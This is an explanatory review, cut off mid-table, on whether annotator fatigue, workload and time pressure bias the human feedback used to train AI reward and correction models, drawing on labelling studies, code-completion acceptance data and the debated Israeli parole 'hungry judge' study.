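# Rater state in human feedback: can preference and correction models learn fatigue, workload and time pressure instead of judgment?

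## What is a rater's state, and how does it enter feedback data?

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. People compare two answers from a model, or score, correct, accept or reject a single answer, and training then pushes the model towards whatever they favoured. Anyone whose response is used this way is a rater, whether a paid or recruited labeller (an annotator) or an ordinary user of a product. Rater state means a rater's temporary condition while judging, such as being tired, overloaded or short of time.

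Suppose that at 9 a.m. an annotator compares two answers to a question about mixing medicines. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and better laid out, but has an error in its fourth paragraph. The annotator reads both to the end and picks A. Late in the afternoon, the annotator sees the same pair again, with twenty items left and ten minutes to finish them. This time the annotator skims and picks B. The two labels conflict, and many datasets don't record which one came from the full reading.

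### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes the usual way of collecting comparisons. Annotators see two answers and rate their preference on a scale, often of five points, from "A much better" to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points to rule out ties. Before training, developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the annotator preferred.

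A reward model, also called a preference model, learns from these labels to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and A has a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give A a 50% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. If fresh raters choose A 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If adding end-of-shift labels pulls A's share down to 60%, the gap drops to about 0.4. If A's share falls below half, B gets the higher score. In the standard setup, the scores depend only on the prompt and the answer, so the formula has no term for whether the rater was in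 a hurry.

The reward model then stands in for the raters by scoring new answers from the policy, the model that writes them. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that a consistent bias in the labels could affect the reward model and, through it, the policy. The paper proposes a hypothesis, has no rater data, and uses illustrative numbers.

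### Edits, acceptances and rejections

A lot of feedback comes from people who are just trying to get their own work done. A correction model learns to predict or imitate their edits, acceptances or rejections.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to train a model on a single edit. If a user rewrites part of an email drafted by an assistant, developers can train the model to produce the rewritten text, treat the rewrite as the winner of a comparison against the draft, or count the changes and train the model to reduce that number. The paper assumes that such edits are of reasonable quality, since users have a stake in their own task. That seems fair on average, but the assumption is weakest where rater state matters. The scheme treats an untouched draft as an edit with zero changes, so when a hurried user sends a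 flawed email as it stands, the flawed text becomes a target to imitate. The experiments used simulated users, so they don't show how often real users do this.

Acceptances are simpler and far more plentiful. The code editor Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests a programmer's next change, handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25%. The policy therefore has to learn, at least implicitly, when people accept suggestions. The real reward is more complicated, but it also depends on what users accept.

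Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the cycle takes about five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. A batch of feedback collected that quickly could over-represent people at one point in their working day, though having users in many time zones would weaken the effect. Neither the Tab post nor the Composer post reports a test of this.

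Accepting a suggestion is also weaker evidence of approval than it seems, because programmers often accept one as something to work from. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) tracked suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, after 2,047 users had accepted them. Ten minutes later, the average user had left 46% of them unchanged, and 76% either unchanged or only modestly changed.

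### State, trait, occasion noise and disagreement

A rater trait is a lasting characteristic, such as expertise, values or habitual leniency. Differences in traits produce real disagreement, which some projects deliberately collect. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries gave their own opinions instead of applying a rubric, with a median of 67 comparisons each. Two of them can choose opposite answers without either having made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly treats disagreement that stems from beliefs and experience as signal, and disagreement caused by lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or error as noise.

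A rater's state is noise by that definition, because it obscures what the rater would otherwise have said. But "noise" suggests errors that cancel out, and these errors need not cancel if everybody at the end of a shift errs in the same direction.

Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case on different occasions. It can come from the rater's state but also, probably often, from near-indifference between the two answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Judgments of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

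Repeated ratings look steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. Staying within one point is a lenient standard, though, since a one-point move on a preference scale can turn a win into a tie. Changes between repeats can also have a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, in runs months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently, and the sequence of labels tended to start one step earlier or later. These samples are small (one is a single person), and a repeat test alone can show that judgments change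 but not whether tiredness changed them.

State and trait are easy to confuse in practice. Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 21.2% of Copilot's suggestions during typical working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. When the researchers modelled acceptance from each user's habits, the hour and day themselves mattered very little. Acceptance depended more on whether users were coding at their own usual time: people who normally worked on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they occasionally worked at a weekend. Much of the raw difference may come from who is coding at each hour, and on what, rather than from relaxed people being more generous. This is confounding, where a third factor creates a false appearance of cause and effect.

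A rater's state distorts feedback when it makes the feedback differ from the rater's considered judgment, meaning the judgment the same rater would give with adequate time, attention and information. This standard is relative to the rater, so a pharmacist and a layperson could both think hard about answers A and B and still differ.

Considered judgment is hard to observe, and obvious substitutes such as response time, the time between seeing an item and labeling it, are poor. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) examined how annotators read the answers they were comparing. Re-reading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, while long reading paths and times were associated with lower agreement. A slow label may therefore reflect care or just a hard choice. The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a decision boundary, is one attempt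 to separate these explanations.

Treating early labels as the clean ones also fails, because raters learn. Lambert writes that in a typical contract, which might run for six weeks, buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Sometimes the buyer's instructions are at fault. According to the documentation for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*, an open collection of human preferences, comments and edits, the company had not made one requirement clear to its supplier, whose annotators later redid some of the edits. Fatigue can lower label quality during the same weeks that practice or better instructions raise it.

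Asking raters to explain themselves helps a little. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute on average to judge an item and about five minutes to talk through their reasoning afterwards. Explaining may bring out a fuller judgment, but raters may also be defending the choice they already made.

### Three routes into a model

A rater's state enters a model most directly as an input, either as the state itself or as something correlated with it. Feedback metadata is the information a system stores with a label, such as the timestamp, response time, rater identity, position in the session and software version. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter that the programmer Parth Thakkar found inside Copilot in 2022. It took eleven inputs, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. A recent rejection might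 be a sign of an impatient user or, just as easily, of a file that the model handles badly.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, built a predictor of this kind from about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers over six months. They tried workday and time of day as inputs but dropped both as insignificant. They kept the developer's and the project's history of acceptance, the interval between suggestions, and the version of the editing software. A gap of two percentage points, like Copilot's, would have been too small to meet their threshold for keeping an input. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of workday or time of day among these developers, but a small one remains possible. Newer versions of the software came with newer versions of the underlying AI model, and accepted suggestions tended to come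 from older versions. Anyone who saw only that acceptance fell over the months could have blamed tired developers, when the cause was probably a worse model.

A rater's state can also show in what they write or click. In one of NVIDIA's sample records, an annotator types "noy" for "not". We can't tell whether that annotator was tired, but a model trained on such data to write comments or edits could learn the mistakes and shortcuts of hurried work along with the content. Reward models are less exposed because their input is normally only the conversation and the answer. In chat-style collection, however, the rater often writes the prompts too, so a clipped or mistyped prompt becomes part of the reward model's input.

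In the remaining route, state enters through the labels alone, without metadata or traces. If hurried raters favour long answers, the reward model learns to score long answers higher without representing hurry. This requires the direction of the labels to change consistently with state, a condition that the formal model of state-dependent preference makes exact. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, for example, that raters under sustained strain would come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional validation. Testing this directly requires records of individual raters over time, which companies keep private.

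### What feedback datasets record

Public datasets vary in how much they record about labellers. One of the fullest is *PRM800K*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), which has 800,000 human labels on steps in AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. Each record contains a labeller code, a submission time and the milliseconds spent. It can also show that the labeller gave up, because the problem was taking too long or the instructions were unclear. However, the submission time in the sample record, 04:34, has no time zone, so we can't tell whether the labeller was working at night.

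Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. LMSYS (2023), the group then running it, released 33,000 conversations with an anonymised user ID and a timestamp. For a later release of 140,000 conversations, LMArena (2025) lists key fields that include a session ID and the order of votes within the session, but not a user ID or response time.

| Dataset | Rater identity | Time of label | Time spent | Position in session |
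|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRM800K* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can be estimated from identity and time |
| LMSYS, 33,000 conversations | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Can be estimated from identity and time |
| LMArena, 140,000 conversations | Session only | Not among key fields | Not among key fields | Yes |
| NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 | Not in sample records | Not in sample records | Not in sample records | Not in sample records |

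Vote order is a bad measure of tiredness in the Arena data because the task changes along with the rater. When LMArena counted later votes as well as first votes, the scores of all Google's Gemini models fell and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. After the first vote, the competing models also received earlier answers as context, often from a rival. When the analysts looked only at cases where the preceding winner was also a Gemini model, the drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to second vote became much smaller.

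Collecting more data on rater state would cost little. *PERSONAJUDGE* logged evaluators' actions in the interface at no extra cost per item. Its timing figures leave out idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, and *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) likewise omitted extreme times to reduce the influence of breaks and distractions. This makes sense for estimating the cost of annotation, but it removes some of the few visible signs of interruption that could be used to study rater state. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available in RLHF data and rater IDs only sometimes, while workload, breaks and earlier exposure to distressing material are usually missing.

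Some raters are now AI models. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies that build the latest models knows how much of the feedback used to train them came from people and how much from AI. GitHub used an automated grader to refine its edit-suggestion model on unlabeled code. An AI rater doesn't get tired, but it may have learned its preferences from people who were tired when they gave feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a model judge's bias can pass through its labels to the next model, even if that model never receives a label from the original raters.

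## Do annotators' labels change as they tire or hurry?

Few projects keep the records needed to see how labels change as annotators work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stored the time of every label. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language spoken mostly in South Africa and Botswana, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. All three were native speakers. They practised on 65 of the tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500.

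### Falling agreement in the Setswana study

The study measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the matches that random choice would produce. It used a version called Randolph's free-marginal kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two annotators choose the same label, and $k$ is the number of labels. With five labels, random picking gives 20% agreement and a kappa of 0. Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1.

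Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in batch 1 to 0.60 in batch 7. At those levels, two annotators would have given the same label to about 94% of tweets in batch 1 and 68% in batch 7. More than half of the fall came between batches 4 and 5, when kappa dropped from 0.82 to 0.64. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which still counts as "excellent" on the usual scale, so a project that reported only that figure would have missed the decline.

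The annotators also gave the same label in longer runs as they went on. The average run rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the practice set to between 1.7 and 1.9 in batches 6 and 7. The rise was steady for two annotators and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign of autopilot, where someone repeats a label without thinking about each tweet.

Runs of the same label could also lengthen because an annotator has come to see more tweets as neutral. The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets with that mix arrive in random order, runs average about 1.6 tweets even if the annotator judges each one independently. With 10% positive, 35% negative and 55% neutral labels, the average would be about 1.8. A shift toward neutral could therefore produce much of the increase.

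Hurry doesn't seem to explain the falling agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in practice to under 9 seconds by batch 6, but the largest speed-up came between batches 1 and 2, while agreement was stable. The sharpest fall in agreement came after speed had levelled off. Annotators had also taken about as long on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where they split. This evidence isn't very strong, because people also speed up as they learn a task, and the median time doesn't show whether they were practised or rushed.

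### Exams, shifting standards or working together?

What did track agreement was how far apart in time the three annotators had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, is the same when they label a tweet less than an hour apart as when they label it up to a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly. If that fully explained the agreement, kappa should fall gradually as the gap grows.

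The number of tweets in each row is also odd. If three people started a batch together and then worked alone, at 9 to 20 seconds a tweet, small differences in pace would soon put them more than a minute apart, and many tweets would land in the second row of the table. Only 120 did, against 901 in the first row. The annotators may have worked side by side and kept pace, or the software may have saved some labels together. The paper describes them as working independently, and they couldn't see each other's labels, but the three students could still have talked if they were in the same room.

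If the three annotators did talk, the kappa of 0.98 partly reflects joint decisions, and part of the later fall would come from the end of joint sessions. The average gap between annotators was under a day in batches 1 and 2 and over 20 days in batch 7. Going from mostly same-minute labels to labels more than a day apart could lower kappa from above 0.9 to about 0.65 even if nobody became more tired. But this calculation is partly circular, because the tweets with long gaps come largely from the late batches, where something else may have lowered agreement. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within a single batch would help, and the released timestamps make that possible.

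The dates are also consistent with exam pressure. The annotators labelled batches 1 to 3 in March, during normal lectures. They labelled batch 5 from 10 to 18 April, around the end of the university's first quarter, when assignments and tests pile up, and batch 7 from 24 April to 24 May, running into preparation for the end of the semester. The later batches also contained more and longer breaks, so tiredness from the labelling itself is a poor explanation and competing work is more plausible. But this is a single comparison of seven batches with one university's calendar, made after the fact, and anything else that increased over those ten weeks would fit equally well.

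The students' standards could also have drifted apart. The guidelines told them to label a factual statement about a bad event neutral and an explicit judgment negative. The two are hard to tell apart in political tweets, which are often indirect or ironic, and pairs of annotators disagreed over them 1,448 times, more than three times as often as over any other pair of labels. Three people who discussed the rule in March might well apply it differently by May, even while paying full attention. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that future projects repeat a small fixed set of tweets at the start of each batch, which would show whether annotators contradict their own earlier labels.

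Harder tweets seem a less likely cause. Agreement hardly changed with a tweet's length, or with how confidently software identified its language as Setswana. But neither measure captures irony, so the late batches could still have included a run of unusually indirect tweets.

Agreement clearly fell in this study, but if the annotators worked together at first and later stopped, that could explain much of the drop, so the effect of fatigue is unclear. The kind of fatigue that matters most for training also might not show up as a drop in kappa. If three tired annotators all fell back on "neutral", they would agree more often and kappa would rise, even as the labels moved away from their considered judgment. The researchers trained sentiment models on labels from the whole project but didn't compare models trained on early and late batches.

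### Sudden lapses in image labelling

When images have a known right answer, researchers can measure accuracy as well as agreement. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) paid 2,571 crowd workers to sort low-resolution photographs into ten categories, such as frog or truck. Each worker labelled 200 images in about 15 minutes on average. The researchers asked for quick and accurate answers but set no time limit. After every 20 images, they included an obvious one to check whether the worker was paying attention. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10H.

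In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each of the 2,571 workers' accuracy on their first 100 images with that on their last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%). Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks.

Some falls of this size would happen by chance. Average accuracy was 94.9%. If every worker had exactly that chance of getting each image right from start to finish, the difference between their two halves would have a standard deviation of

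$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.949 \times 0.051}{100}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about 3 points. A fall of more than 10 points would be rare, and we would expect only one or two among 2,571 people. Real workers aren't equally accurate, though, and the scores of weaker ones fluctuate more. If a tenth of the workers were right 85% of the time, chance would produce about five such falls in that group alone.

So chance probably explains some of the 18 falls but not all of them. Counting the workers who improved by more than 10 points would be a simple check, since chance produces as many rises as falls, but Mou and colleagues report only the falls.

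Individual workers' accuracy over the session is more convincing evidence. Worker 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered, which would almost never happen by chance to someone who is right 95% of the time. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. A few others were close to 10% for most of the session, about what random clicking would produce with ten categories. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the drops.

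It's harder to say what state these workers were in. Fifteen minutes is very short for the kind of fatigue that builds up over a shift, and some of the curves look more like distraction or giving up. Attention checks are a weak defence against such brief lapses. With one check for every 20 images, a lapse lasting 20 images includes only about one, and worker 1004 passed nine out of ten checks.

A search for falls of more than 10 points would also miss a small decline shared by all annotators. Such a decline could affect a trained model more than the lapses of 18 people, whose labels are under 1% of the data. Mou and colleagues used the accuracy curves of three of these workers for a different purpose, to train a system that decides when to hand a case to a human.

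### Stable quality over months, and practice at the start

The best evidence against a general decline comes from people who did the same small tasks for months. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined about nine million contributions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace that also supplied the CIFAR-10H workers. The workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. Hata and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers and followed everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks.

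| Task | Workers followed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

None of these averages changed by more than 1.3 points. Workers on the checking task, the only one with timing data, also became about 25% faster. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that months of repetitive labelling wear people down.

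This is weaker evidence about tired or hurried raters, because conditions were easy. Tasks that took about four minutes had a limit of two and a half hours, and workers could stop whenever they liked. Hata and colleagues suggest that people may take a break or leave when they feel tired. In their own experiment, they randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a task that required a rating of either 96% or 70%, and let some of them see their rating. Accuracy was about the same under both requirements, but of the 267 workers who needed 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped after it fell below 96%. Quality among the remaining workers is therefore stable partly because others left.

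The analysis also measured time as a share of each worker's total tasks. If workers got a little worse at the end of each evening and recovered by the next day, these dips would mostly average out. The study is good evidence against a decline over months, but weaker evidence against a decline within a day.

Workers' wording also became less varied. The share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. About 7% of the workers describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, came to write similar sentences that would fit almost any picture. These sentences were correct, so an accuracy score wouldn't show the change, but a correction model trained to imitate what people write could still learn it.

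Label quality can also improve early in the work. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) studied 44 students in Germany and Turkey who labelled tweets about a US presidential debate. The students sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets. To estimate label quality, the researchers trained small prediction models on the labels. Models usually did better when trained on easy tweets than on difficult ones for tweets 26 to 50, but there was no clear difference for the first 25. The researchers suggest that early labels were noisy enough to hide the advantage of easy tweets. This evidence is indirect and comes from a small sample, and the study left out everything after tweet 50, partly to avoid fatigue.

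Many of Hata and colleagues' workers also showed a brief learning curve over their first few tasks, and *Much Ado About Time* (2016) reports that workers labelling videos improved as they became familiar with the task. An average could therefore stay flat because gains from practice offset the effects of fatigue.

Workers who spend longer on a task don't reliably give more accurate labels. In *Much Ado About Time*, workers who took longer found slightly more of what was in the videos (a correlation of 0.23), but their labels were hardly more likely to be right (0.04). *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) reports that unusually fast and unusually slow workers both tend to be less accurate.

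### Time limits assigned at random

People who hurry may differ from people who don't in skill, pay or the items they receive. An experiment can avoid this by choosing at random who has to hurry. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, recruited 30 workers to name the dog breeds in 250 photographs. Each worker was randomly assigned to see every photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, and could then take as long as they liked to answer.

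Average accuracy was 88.3% with a limit of 0.1 seconds, 97.8% with 1 second and 96.0% with 2.5 seconds. Each group had only about ten people, so the slight drop at 2.5 seconds could be chance. The drop at 0.1 seconds was much larger, especially when the important detail was hard to see. For dogs that appeared small in the photograph, accuracy was 68.8% with 0.1 seconds and 95.0% with 1 second.

Voting removed most of these errors. When at least two out of three workers in the 0.1-second group chose the same breed, they were right 99.6% of the time. But only 161 of the 250 photographs had that much agreement, compared with 212 in the 1-second group.

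Voting would help less when raters compare two answers, because everyone who is wrong picks the same answer, whereas people choosing among ten breeds often make different mistakes. If three raters are each right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority would be right about 96% of the time. If hurry leads all three to favour the longer answer, their errors aren't independent and voting helps even less.

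Lim and colleagues saw no major effect of fatigue. They plotted the accuracy of five workers from each group, and it mostly held steady through the task, although two people in the 0.1-second group dipped at about the same point. But glancing at a dog for a tenth of a second is very different from skimming a page of text. They also describe an earlier study by Walczyk and colleagues, in which students' reading comprehension improved under mild time pressure and declined under severe pressure. A time limit may therefore help or harm, depending on how tight it is.

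Researchers could test for fatigue the same way, by assigning some annotators to long sessions and others to short ones, then comparing their labels on the same items. The Setswana study, the CIFAR-10H analysis and the study of long-term workers instead observed people whose hours depended on the task and on their own choices.

### What raters say about their work

Annotators' reports are a useful clue to their state but a poor measure of their errors. In Lim and colleagues' survey, six people in the 0.1-second group commented that the limit was too short. Four people in the 1-second group and three in the 2.5-second group said the same, though average accuracy in both of those groups was at least 96%. Four people in the 2.5-second group wanted to go faster.

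Reported effort also depends on the tools. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024), ten employees of a technology company labeled chatbot conversations in a spreadsheet and in a purpose-built program that displayed the rules and blocked invalid labels. They reported a lower mental load with the program, and the work took no longer. The study is small, but it suggests that two annotators who have worked the same hours using different tools may not be equally tired.

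Paid AI raters describe much more pressure than Hata and colleagues' workers faced. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, recalls tasks that included reviewing AI models' output. The tasks had timers, the company calculated performance from the time spent, and the software could time out and give a task to somebody else. Salomons, whose previous government job had put checking before speed, felt forced to rush.

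In the Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026), a worker under the pseudonym Katya describes another kind of pressure. The data company Mercor had abruptly cancelled Katya's previous project. On a Sunday evening it offered a new one, with training to start 45 minutes after the contract was signed. Katya accepted and kept working until sleep was unavoidable. The job was to judge how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, which is close to what a reward model learns.

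Others besides these two people have made this complaint. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers from the Communications Workers of America, includes time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training under workers' lack of control over their work. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) also describes the job as gruelling and low-paid.

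These accounts describe working conditions, but none compares labels made under pressure with labels made without it. They do show that people whose labels train language models may not be free to take a break or leave when tired, as Hata and colleagues' workers were. If everyone on a project works against the same timer, the dataset contains no unhurried labels for comparison, and the timer's effect would look like an ordinary preference.

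### From single labels to comparisons

The labelling studies above measured single labels, written descriptions or yes-or-no checks, and mostly compared them with a right answer or a majority vote. None collected choices between two answers, so applying their results to preference data is an inference.

Some of that inference seems reasonable. People can lapse in the middle of a session and still pass attention checks. Practice changes the first labels in a session, whatever the task. The Setswana annotators disagreed most at the unclear boundary between negative and neutral. The equivalent in preference data is a pair of almost equally good answers, where a small change in attention or standards could easily change the choice.

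Other differences could make comparisons more vulnerable than single labels. By the later batches, a Setswana annotator typically spent under 9 seconds on a tweet, so skimming could save little time. Skimming two long answers saves far more, and the shortcuts raters take when they skim, such as favouring the longer answer, would bias many of them in the same direction. Lapses in image labelling produce more scattered mistakes. This greater vulnerability is plausible, but the evidence from single labels doesn't establish it.

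A direct test would show raters the same pairs of answers at random points in their sessions, with the order within each pair shuffled. It would need to record both how often choices change and in which direction, to tell a shared bias from noise.

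## Do judges decide differently depending on the time of day?

Courts should be a better place than annotation projects to look for fatigue, because the judges are experienced, the stakes are high, and a case file records much of what ought to determine the outcome. The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported that prisoners were far more likely to get a favorable ruling just after a judge's meal break than just before one.

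### The parole study

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had more than 22 years' experience on average, and their two parole boards handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Most of the cases (78%) were parole requests. The rest were requests for something smaller, such as a transfer to another prison or the removal of a tracking device. A criminologist and a social worker advised the judge, who heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

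Two meals split the day into three sessions. The judges stopped for a late-morning snack after about 8 cases on average, and for lunch after another 11 or so. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, and returned to about 65% after each meal.

The "nearly zero" figure rests on few cases, because only the longer sessions reached the latest positions. The gap was still very large when Danziger and colleagues compared the first three cases of a session with the last three, for male felons who had a rehabilitation programme arranged and no earlier imprisonment. Depending on how long the men had served, 52% to 63% succeeded early in a session and 9% to 27% succeeded late. Nearly half of the unfavourable rulings postponed the decision, typically for about a month, rather than refusing the request. These delays made up about 31% of all rulings.

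The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations with a regression that compared each judge's rulings with that judge's own tendencies. It controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, earlier imprisonments, the rehabilitation programme, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. In the simplest version, six of the nine early positions (the first three cases in each of three sessions) still had clearly higher odds of success. The researchers also considered whether judges had a daily quota of favourable rulings and became stricter after filling it. Instead, a judge who had granted more requests so far that day was more likely to grant the next one.

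They proposed mental depletion as the explanation. In this theory, each decision uses up a limited mental resource, and a depleted person falls back on the easiest option, which for a parole judge is to leave the prisoner where they are. Favourable rulings did seem to take more work. They averaged 7.4 minutes, against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

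Danziger and colleagues were fairly cautious about this account. They didn't measure the judges' mental resources or mood, and they couldn't separate the effect of food from that of rest, because every break included a meal. When they put the number of cases and the minutes since the last break into one model, only the number of cases mattered. That hints that the cause is making decisions rather than the passage of time, but the two rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

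### Did weaker cases come last?

This depends on late cases being much like early ones. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because the order of cases depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers couldn't see how the session was going. The judge chose when to take a break but learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this in a letter to the same journal later that year. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. According to the letter's figures, quoted by Chatziathanasiou (2022) in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, unrepresented prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the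 time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

On those figures, representation can't explain the whole curve. Even if every prisoner heard early had a lawyer and every prisoner heard late had none, the success rate would fall only from 35% to 15%. The fall would be steeper if lawyers put their best cases first, and differences between prisons could make it steeper still.

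Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they added legal representation to their analysis. They also said that the order didn't depend on the prison, and that too few lawyers had several clients to affect the result. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply incomplete. The researchers knew which prison the cases came from on only five of the 50 days, and they didn't report how much the effect shrank once they took lawyers into account. The reply is therefore decent evidence that legal representation doesn't explain the whole effect, but it doesn't show how much of the effect it does explain.

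### Is the effect too large to be fatigue?

Psychologist Daniel Lakens dismissed the study in a 2017 blog post because the effect is so large. According to Chatziathanasiou, Lakens argued that if hunger impaired people this much, everyday life would visibly go wrong shortly before lunch, or societies would have organized themselves long ago to prevent it.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, puts a number on the same worry. Psychologists often express an effect as $d$, the number of standard deviations between two groups, and usually call anything above 0.8 large. For a fall from 65% to 5%, the standard conversion from odds gives

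$$d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.05/0.95}\right) \approx 1.96.$$

Laboratory studies of mental depletion find much smaller effects. Glöckner cites a pooled analysis that puts the effect between −0.10 and 0.25 after correcting for unpublished results, and a joint experiment by 23 laboratories that found 0.04. Converted back to success rates, an effect of 0.25 would lower a 65% rate to about 54%, and 0.04 would lower it to about 63%.

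A morning of parole hearings may well tire people more than a short laboratory task, as Glöckner concedes, so the laboratory figures don't set a firm upper limit on the effect of depletion. The objection also concerns only the cause of the pattern. The judges did grant few requests late in their sessions, and if depletion can explain only a small part of that, something else must explain the rest.

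### How a rested judge could produce the same curve

Glöckner suggests that judges' time management could explain the drop in favourable rulings before breaks. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear fewer deserving cases then, even if fatigue never affects a ruling.

To see how large this effect could be, Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires and never makes a mistake. The program generates 10,000 cases in random order and marks 36% of them as deserving a favourable ruling, as in the parole data. It gives each case a length, averaging 7.37 minutes for favourable cases and 5.21 for the others, with a standard deviation of two minutes. The judge works in sessions of up to an hour. If the next case would run past the hour, the judge takes a break and begins the next session with that case.

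Almost any case fits in the time left when that is 15 minutes, but when it is five minutes, 46% of unfavourable cases fit and only 12% of favourable ones do. Glöckner gives the five-minute percentages, and the other rows below follow from the same assumptions.

| Minutes left in the session | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of the cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
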